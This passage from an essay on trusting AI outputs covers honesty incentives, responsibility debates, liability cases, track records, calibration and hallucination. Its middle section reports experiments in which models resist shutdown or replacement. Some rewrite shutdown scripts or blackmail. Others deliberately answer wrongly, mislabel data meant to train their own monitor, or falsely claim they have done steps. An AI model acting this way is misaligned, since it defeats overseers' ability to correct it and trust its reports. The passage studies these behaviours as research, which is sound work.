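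Nobody suffered when those sales fell, so a defender of the argument can say that the models risked nothing and were only responding to text about sales. But a customer who wants to know whether a jacket is waterproof benefits from that response whether or not the merchant minded losing the money.

Penalties work better on some models than on others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), six models played a game in which each player could announce how many tokens it would put into a common pool and then put in fewer. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds without a manager and in all of them with a manager who could punish players. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of rounds, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still false, depending on the type of manager. Deception rose in most of the models when the punishment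 became anonymous.

A penalty also deters a speaker less when people already trust it, because they are less likely to catch it lying. Yang and colleagues assumed that buyers look less closely at what a well-rated seller claims. With their settings, a misled buyer was about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the worst rating as about one with the best, so the penalty for the top-rated seller had to be about 4.6 times as large to deter both equally. A chatbot that people have stopped checking therefore needs either much heavier penalties or some other reason to be honest.

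People often have another reason to be honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and received more money for reporting a better result. No one could tell whether an individual had lied, so a purely self-interested person would have claimed the maximum. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the sums were 500 times larger. Further experiments suggested that people wanted both to be honest and to look honest.

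So even among living things, honesty does not depend entirely on having something to lose. Training might also dispose a machine to output the truth when no penalty applies. In the tests of company agents, further training aimed at honesty reduced deception. Finding out whether such training has worked in a given model requires testing the model, since knowing whether it can die would not settle the question.

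### Building a machine with something to lose

Neuroscientists have proposed giving machines the vulnerability that Steane thinks they lack. Living things keep conditions such as temperature within the range they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) suggested building machines that must maintain themselves similarly, so that they might come to care about what they do or think. For example, a robot made of soft materials with built-in sensors could detect a cut in its skin and repair it. Man and Damasio think that feelings in living things express how well the body is doing, and that such a robot might have something equivalent.

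Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a very simple version in software. Their neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits it accepted changed its learning rate, which is how much it adjusts after each example. Accepting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and accepting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals the network simulated the effect of accepting the current digit, and accepted it only if this would improve its accuracy on recent examples. If it misread the digit, it could damage its own ability to learn.

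The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. With no swaps, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate. When a swap came every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the vulnerable one kept learning. The researchers did not compare the vulnerable network with the standard methods engineers use to adjust learning rates, so its practical advantage is uncertain.

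This is evidence that tying a machine's functioning to its mistakes can help it to be right in a changing world, but not that the machine would be honest, because the network gained from recognising digits correctly, not from telling anyone the truth about them. A machine that had to protect itself might recognise a danger perfectly and still do better by misreporting it. Man and colleagues joke about what could go wrong with robots optimised for self-preservation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that the earlier proposal was to add empathy through two rules for robots: "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Empathy would help because it would give the machine a concern for other people's interests, which its own vulnerability does not supply.

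### What models did when replacement was the alternative

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested what language models do when the text they are given indicates that they have something to lose. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes one by Palisade, a research group, in which models worked through maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

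In another 2025 experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, models read a fictional company's emails and found a plan to replace them, and some responded with blackmail. Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail was 55.1% when its output described the situation as real, but only 6.5% when its output called it a test.

These results call for caution. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. In the blackmail experiment, harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the behaviour may have been problem-solving. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the amount of human writing about survival in which people plead and justify themselves. That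 explanation of the talk is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a model that can use tools, because disabling a shutdown script has the same effect whatever caused the model to do it.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that separates some of these explanations. In 142 scenarios, a simulated human handed a tool-using model a decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The researchers compared what the model wrote with what it did. They counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the change as self-preservation, without claiming anything about intent. The 15 models did this in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs, and in 70% of those the step the human needed never took place. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

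The size of the threatened loss made the largest difference. The model blocked the needed step in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced only restriction. Making the consequences of being seen resisting worse for the model had no significant effect.

The most useful comparisons kept the task the same and changed whether the model itself stood to lose from the result. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. They were also more likely to mislabel deceptive transcripts when the labels would train a monitor for the model itself (21%) than when the monitor was for another agent or a human employee (7%).

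Other comparisons suggest that self-interest was not the motive. Models resisted an instruction to uninstall themselves and delete their memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the model.

When a model did resist a change, what it said matched what it did in only 43% of cases. In 35% the model promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it said it had done something it had not.

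Having a stake in an outcome does not have to lead to deception. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. In one training answer to "Are you alive?", the model denies being biologically alive, then explains that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. In one later test, a model with this kind of training argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive. Without being biologically alive, it behaved as a person with an interest in a decision ought to behave.

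The incentive condition helps to explain why raising the stakes can make a speaker less honest. Suppose someone asks a machine whether it caused an error, and admitting it means certain deletion, a loss of 100. If the machine denies it, it will be deleted only if someone finds out, and a 20% chance of that makes the expected loss 20. Lying therefore reduces the expected loss by 80, and would reduce it by 160 if deletion were twice as bad. Honesty would be the better choice only if the penalty for a discovered lie were at least five times the penalty for admitting the fault, and if admission already means deletion, there may be no heavier penalty left.

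So Steane's proposal could work only if the machine risked death for lying and not for telling an unwelcome truth. Doctors and pilots have the same reason to hide a mistake when admitting it would end their careers. Someone who wants a machine to report its own faults honestly should check that nothing in its instructions or files links an admission to deletion, and should compare the report with records the machine cannot alter. A question about tomorrow's rain does not raise this difficulty, because the answer normally has no consequences for the machine.

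## Finding who answers for what a machine says

The company behind a chatbot often has something to lose when an answer is false, even if the chatbot doesn't. The company is accountable for the answer if it would have to explain the mistake, take the blame and pay for the damage. That gives users some of the reassurance that patients get from a hospital laboratory. But a company can compensate someone for a false answer that nobody there can explain, and an engineer who could explain it may owe the user nothing.

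### Koskinen's dilemma

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists who use AI often have nobody who can properly answer for their tools. Her argument builds on Hardwig's and goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check for themselves.
2. They manage this dependence by trusting those colleagues, within limits that training, peer review and written records help to enforce.
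3. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. A scientist may use an instrument she does not understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.
5. AI tools cannot take responsibility for their results.
6. Nobody fully understands how many of these tools reach their results, so nobody can take full responsibility for the tools either.
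7. Scientists who use such tools are therefore relying on them blindly, and the usual account of trust in science cannot justify this.

The fourth step lets biologists use microscopes that they could not build. A biologist who doubts an image can ask the engineers about it or learn optics herself. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 2009 that some computer simulations run too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to follow, however much they study. Koskinen thinks programs that learn from data are opaque in the same way, even to their developers.

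Her example is an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch to fool programs that name the objects in photographs. When they put a printed copy in a scene, the programs reported a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a program mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake, and she could not ask anyone to trace exactly how it happened.

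Responsibility matters for choices as well as mistakes. Any method of finding tumours has to balance false alarms against missed cancers. If a radiologist chooses that balance, her colleagues can ask her to defend it. A trained program may strike a different balance for different groups of patients without anyone having decided that it should.

Philosophers therefore face a dilemma. If they hold that science depends on trust between responsible people, they cannot explain why results from opaque tools are acceptable. If they accept those results because the tools have passed tests, as Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose, they leave out the responsibility that trust was supposed to provide. Koskinen grants that the second option is a good description of what scientists do.

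She also considers treating the scientist and the tool as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some defenders of this idea say the scientist must be able to notice when the tool goes wrong, but the tool may be too opaque for that. Andy Clark drops this requirement because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that historians do not accept a recollection as evidence just because somebody has it. Scientists likewise have to justify their claims publicly, without relying on what happened in anyone's head.

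The second step is the easiest to question, because a scientist can learn from a tool with a good record without trusting it or relying on it blindly. She still depends on honest people to vouch for the tests, but they do not have to understand every step of the calculation.

### Peters's reply

In a January 2024 reply, *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Uwe Peters first narrows the problem. Many programs that scientists use are simple enough to understand, and these sometimes perform as well as opaque ones. Scientists can also use an opaque program to suggest a hypothesis and then test it by other means, in which case it matters little where the hypothesis came from.

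His main objection is to the sixth step. Koskinen assumes that taking full responsibility for a system requires fully understanding how it works. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that parents often have to answer for damage their three-year-old causes, although they do not understand everything that goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own brains either, so on Koskinen's standard not even a scientist could take responsibility for the scientist's conclusions. He adds that her standard might let developers escape responsibility by pointing out that their product is opaque.

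The example of the child shows that people can owe compensation for something they do not understand, but not that they can vouch for it. A mother who pays for a broken window is not guaranteeing that her son's account of how it broke is true. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her answer of May 2024, which Peters quotes in his second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools, but denies that they can take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. Taking that kind of responsibility requires being able to explain, when asked, on what basis the tool sorted each case.

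The example of the scientist is better. In the second reply, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the region that worried her, describe her training and cite her record, but she cannot prove that nothing else influenced her. Developers can offer similar reasons for a program's diagnosis, for instance by hiding the region that seemed to matter and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Peters concludes that trust and responsibility come in degrees, and that uncertainty about an opaque tool may lower them without removing them.

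He is right that full understanding is too much to ask, since no human expert could meet that standard. His own standard is reasonable, but developers can meet it much more easily for some systems than for others. The makers of a program that reads one kind of scan can test it on thousands of similar scans and then answer for its error rate, but the makers of a chatbot cannot do this for every kind of question users might ask. So the reply largely succeeds for the specialised tools Koskinen mostly discusses, provided somebody has tested them well. It helps much less with a chatbot's answer to a question unlike any its makers tried.

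### Following trust back to people

If a driver who trusts a bridge is really trusting its engineers, perhaps a chatbot's user is trusting the people behind it. Those people have different jobs and can vouch for different things.

Suppose a patient asks her hospital's chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. The model's developer can say how it trained the model and how often the model answered test questions about medicines correctly. The hospital can say why it chose this model, what instructions and drug information it added, and whether a pharmacist reads any of the answers. An outside auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the developer reported them accurately. A regulator can check whether the companies followed the law and punish them if they did not.

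None of these people has seen the answer about the painkiller. If it is wrong, all of them may still have told the truth about their own part. The auditor may have examined last month's version of the model, or the developer's tests may have included each drug but not the two together. Nobody at the developer could list the answers its model will give, whereas engineers can calculate the load on a bridge before anyone drives across it. The chain therefore supports a claim about a kind of answer under certain conditions, and gives no support when a question falls outside them.

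People can still agree to pay for results they did not foresee. A hospital could promise to compensate any patient whom its chatbot misleads, without knowing how the next mistake will happen. That would give it a reason to test the chatbot more widely and have a pharmacist check the riskiest answers. The promise would also be some evidence of the hospital's confidence in the chatbot, but patients couldn't use it to work out which answers are wrong.

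In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) think that most members of the public cannot follow such a chain. People often do not know that they are dealing with AI, and they lack both the time and the training to assess each system. In a hospital, people believe a stranger in a white coat because they assume that hospitals check who wears one. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI has to work similarly, as trust in a whole system of rules rather than in any single program or company. That system would include documents that outsiders can audit and penalties that people can see working.

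This is a good description of how people cope with experts they cannot judge. It also means that if the rules are weak, the public's trust can be misplaced everywhere at once. A white coat is a useful sign only if somebody stops impostors from wearing one, and an auditor's certificate only if the audit covered the kind of question the user is asking.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Researchers at Google proposed a more detailed system in March 2026. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are concerned with AI systems that look for, assess and spread information with little supervision. They want these systems to have three properties:

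- **Competence.** The system should meet an agreed standard in its subject before people depend on it. It should also keep up with new information, tell established facts from speculation, and assess the reliability of other sources, including other AI systems.
- **Falsifiability.** People should be able to find out if a claim is wrong. The system should show its evidence and how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would make its conclusion fail.
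- **Virtuous behaviour.** The system should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes. What counts is reliable behaviour, whatever the system's inner states are like.

Tests have to establish whether a given system has these properties. The other half of the framework would make systems and their owners traceable. Each system would carry a credential, a digital identity that is hard to forge, listing details such as its owner and model version. Signed provenance records would show who or what produced a piece of content, and on whose authority. When one system asked another for information, both would log the question, its purpose, the answer and a summary of how it was produced. If two systems disagreed, another system could examine their logs. The framework also includes public records of important model updates and ways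 to retract outputs that prove false.

Such records would have helped the patient with the painkiller, because an investigator could have used them to find out whether the chatbot used an old drug list, the hospital's instructions misled it, or the model made the mistake on its own. Without them, the hospital and the developer could each blame the other. But the records mostly help after something has gone wrong. A false answer can carry a valid signature, and Marchal and colleagues concede that the records show who generated content without guaranteeing that the source is trustworthy.

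Falsifiability has a related problem, because although models can already explain their answers, Marchal and colleagues note that these explanations are sometimes plausible stories that do not match how the model reached the answer. They also cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can make people rely on a system too much. The credentials work only if most developers adopt them, since a system outside the scheme leaves a gap in the record. Someone could also use the same records to spy on users, so more accountability may mean less privacy.

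### What the law requires of developers

Several new laws require some of this openness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first American state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

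None of these duties makes a developer accountable to a user for an ordinary false answer. Legislators wrote the three laws mainly with catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer would not normally have to report a wrong answer about a painkiller. The laws could still help users indirectly, because a company that must describe its safety practices in public may have to answer for describing them falsely.

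The European Union's AI Act covers many more systems and sorts them by risk. In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) describe it as dividing the work of establishing trustworthiness among providers, deployers, users and authorities. Its requirements stand in for trustworthiness that a patient could not assess herself. But the Act directly offers little to someone harmed by a false statement. In a judgment against Google, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) held that the parts already in force allowed only a complaint to the supervising authority, alongside any remedies under other laws. People have instead held companies to account under those other laws.

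### The airline that had to answer for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. It also gave him a link to the airline's policy, which contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

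Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It rejected the idea in February 2024, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal reasoned that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently given him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by relying on it. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports damages of $650.88. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law, which had made people liable for automated tools that they programmed in advance.

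The tribunal could hold Air Canada responsible without anyone having foreseen the chatbot's answer or explained how it arose. But the case was unusually simple because the answer was about the airline's own fares, and Air Canada could have made it true by honouring the discount. No court can make a false answer about which medicines are safe together true. Moffatt also won because the airline had been careless. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have defeated the same claim, even if the customer had been just as badly misled.

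Small payments may not make a company more careful. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 customers a year, each loses $650, and only five complain successfully. The company pays $3,250, so it saves money by ignoring a fault that would cost $20,000 to fix. If all 100 recovered their losses, it would owe $65,000, and fixing the fault would be cheaper.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that companies should answer for AI as they would for human employees. Otherwise, they argue, a company could escape liability by replacing a careful writer with an error-prone machine. They accept that some AI services might then become too expensive to run. They also estimate that Google's AI summaries contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces a summary, so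 the real number is probably lower, but even a small fraction of that many errors would be far too many to take to court.

### Whose statement is an AI summary?

Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about the airline itself, whereas the Munich case concerned claims about other companies. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two German publishers to subscription scams. The publishers said the program had confused them with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and so was liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed in May 2026 and ordered Google to stop spreading most of the disputed claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries used their own words, they contained claims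 found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left victims without a remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of direct liability the unusual part of the case.

The summaries included links to their sources, a simple form of the provenance records that Marchal and colleagues recommend. The links let a careful reader check the accusation but did not keep it from appearing. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this defence because the summary was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

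Getting the accusations corrected was slow. The judgment records that the publishers wrote to Google on 2 February and learned that Google could not handle their complaint through the email address they had used. They sent it again through an online form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. According to the publishers, a search between those dates still produced much the same accusations.

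The law is not settled. Google said it would appeal the Munich decision, and a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries days after that decision. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges did so because users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The two courts applied different areas of law, so both results could stand, but they disagree about whose statement a summary is.

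Even the Munich decision directly protects only the people a summary describes, not the people who read it. A reader who cancelled an order because of the false accusation would have to bring her own claim and show that Google owed her a duty and that she lost money by believing the summary. When a wrong answer would do serious harm, a reader can look for a person or organisation willing to confirm that particular statement. Moffatt could have asked Air Canada's staff to confirm the refund in writing before he bought his ticket.

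## Testing whether a machine is right often enough

Often nobody will confirm a particular answer, so a user's best evidence is how often the machine has been right before. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has an exceptionally good record. Its predictions cover over 200 million proteins, and a large share of those checked against data have proved very accurate. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction too, at least as a very close approximation.

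AlphaFold is only asked about proteins, but a chatbot can be asked about anything, so it is much harder to say which of the chatbot's past answers help predict whether its next one will be right.

### What a track record has to show

Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a chatbot is reliable about which medicines are safe to take together. She asks it about 20 pairs, and it is right about 18.

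The pairs have to resemble the ones her patients will ask about. If she took them from a textbook's list of famous interactions, she learns little about how the chatbot handles rare ones. A chatbot can also score well overall while making the errors that matter. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that almost never detects it will still be right about nearly everyone. Similarly, if most of the pharmacist's pairs are safe, a chatbot that calls every pair safe will score well. She should count separately how many dangerous pairs the chatbot called safe.

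Twenty cases are also too few. If a machine gets 18 out of 20 answers right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. That is roughly the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 180 out of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 94%. Even 30 right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly one in ten.

The test answers must not have leaked into the model's training. A model trained on the answers can get full marks without understanding the subject, like a student who has seen the exam paper. One way to detect this is to keep some questions secret. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts, using both public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorised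 the public answers should have scored higher on those questions.

The answers should also stay the same when the wording changes. The pharmacist can swap the order of the two medicines or use brand names. If the chatbot then changes its verdict, she knows that at least one of its answers is wrong, though not which. Sometimes repeating the same question is enough to expose an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than inconsistent ones, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

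### Computational reliabilism

The pharmacist can run all these tests without knowing how the chatbot works. The philosopher Juan Durán argues that she can still have justified beliefs. His theory, computational reliabilism, applies process reliabilism, which Kappel used to explain how scientists can learn from colleagues, to computer programs. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that someone is justified in believing a program's output if and only if it came from a reliable program, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Nobody has to trace how the program reached a particular output, so the belief can be justified even if the program is opaque.

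"Most of the time" is a low standard. A program that was right 60% of the time would meet it but be no use to the pharmacist. But Durán treats reliability as a matter of degree, so the pharmacist can demand more of it when mistakes are dangerous.

By reliability he means a propensity. The program has to be such that it would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has not met yet. A good score is evidence of this propensity, but developers can produce a good score by choosing convenient data or adjusting the program's settings to suit the test. Durán therefore looks for further signs, which he calls reliability indicators, and sorts them into three types:

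- **Technical performance.** This includes error rates, comparisons of the program's outputs with real data, and tests on unfamiliar data. Past failures count too. Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients overdoses because nobody had tested its software properly.
- **Scientific practice.** The program should use sound concepts and theories, and people who know the subject should have helped to build it.
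- **Social assessment.** Other researchers should be able to repeat the results, argue about them and reject the program if it does badly.

He compares this to a microscope. Biologists believe what they see through it because its makers used the laws of optics, because trained people know what to look for, and because other biologists can dispute an observation.

A program that classified people as criminals from their faces shows why Durán wants more than an accuracy score. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 ID photos. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photos. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and whom the courts convict, and the program took none of this into account. Durán concludes that its output did not justify believing that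 anyone was a criminal.

That conclusion is right, though it fits awkwardly with his definition. If the program had classified 95% of new people correctly, its outputs would have been true most of the time. His other indicators make more sense as reasons to doubt that the score would be as high on different photos. He himself asks whether the program would do as well on a larger and more diverse set.

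A machine's reliability can also vary from place to place. Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that this success was exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement.

In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the theory to doctors who use a diagnostic program. They point out that researchers can calculate accuracy only once they know the right answers, and that anyone who already had the right answer would not need the program. A good record is therefore a reason to believe the next diagnosis, but even if the program is very reliable, a doctor cannot tell from its record which diagnoses are wrong.

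### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability is not enough for knowledge. His main example, based on a real study, is a program that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trained it on X-rays of healthy patients from one collection and of infected patients from another. The program learned to use differences between the collections that had nothing to do with Covid, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It did extremely well in testing, but it did worse on images that researchers made by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients.

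Vandenburgh's objection uses the safety condition, which says that someone knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in believing it. A woman who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time, but a minute later she would have had the same belief and been wrong. Similarly, the Covid program may be right about a patient partly because of where he happened to stand. His doctor would then not know that he had Covid, even though the doctor's belief was true and came from a program with a good record.

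A correct diagnosis can also fail to give knowledge because of where the program is used. Suppose a program detects Covid well but mistakes SARS for it. This does no harm in a hospital with no SARS patients, but in one with many, even the program's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the next patient with the same result could easily have SARS.

Reliabilists reply that a program's use of odd features matters only if it causes errors in practice, which people can measure. Durán and Nico Formanek already ask for evidence of robustness and a history of successful use before they call a program reliable. It would also be unfair to demand that a program never be fooled, since people can be fooled too. Vandenburgh accepts this last point. A hacker could alter an X-ray to produce a false diagnosis, but he thinks this threatens knowledge only where such attacks are fairly likely. The program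 has to cope only with the changes that people expect it to meet.

Once he concedes that, the two sides recommend much the same tests. Both would want the hospital to try the program on patients from elsewhere, and on images in which the patient stands differently. They still disagree about a shortcut that never fails where the hospital uses it. A reliabilist would say the doctor is justified in believing the result, while Vandenburgh would say she does not know it. A patient who only wants a correct diagnosis today has little reason to care about this, but the hospital does, because the shortcut may stop working when it buys a new X-ray machine. Chatbots are more exposed to this kind of failure, because people keep asking them new things in new ways.

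### Calibration and the Brier score

A record shows how often a machine is wrong, and it would help if the machine also indicated which answers were doubtful. Many chatbots will give a confidence figure if asked. These figures are useful if they are calibrated, which means that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other figures.

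But calibration is not enough. A forecaster who gives the region's average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. For each answer, let *p* be the stated confidence and *o* be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the answers, and it ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

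Suppose a chatbot answers five questions:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The last column adds up to 1.51, so the Brier score is 1.51 ÷ 5 = 0.302. This is a bad score, worse than the 0.25 a program would get by stating 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the fifth answer, which was wrong but given with 90% confidence. If the chatbot had stated only 20% confidence in that answer, its score would have been 0.148.

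Suppose another chatbot gives the same five answers and states 60% for each. Three of the five are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it scores 0.24. The chatbot that scores 0.148 is better because its confidence helps the user spot a wrong answer. Five answers are enough to show the arithmetic, but measuring calibration properly takes many answers at each level of confidence.

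### Why models guess

People who work on language models call a plausible but false output a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two causes, one in the first stage of training and one in how developers grade models afterwards.

In the first stage of training, a model can learn spelling from patterns that recur everywhere, but it can't work out from any pattern which of 365 dates is a stranger's birthday. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of observations that turn up exactly once is a good estimate of how much is still unseen. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that, under simplified conditions, a model with only this training will hallucinate about facts such as birthdays at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at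 least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. It rarely gets capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them many times.

Post-training could in principle correct this by teaching the model to output "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they end up favouring versions that guess.

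Their proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this idea on four leading models from late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer each question twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this double check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so the model would look worse on an ordinary accuracy table. When the researchers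 stated the scoring rule in the question, all four models scored higher with the double check. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Hallucination has other explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also notes that post-training can encourage falsehoods, because the people who compare answers prefer ones that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. This is a good answer to the claim that every system must hallucinate, but such a program would be useless for most of what people ask. The practical question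 is how many right answers a user would give up to avoid a wrong one.

### The newest results

The best recent result comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Most required adapting a known technique to a new case. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Each problem had an answer, usually a number, that was hard to guess and that a program could check. The models received no human hints but could search the web and write their own programs.

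| Model | Right with web search | Right without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. It got one problem wrong, and no other model solved that one either. The researchers first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model's answers were correct.

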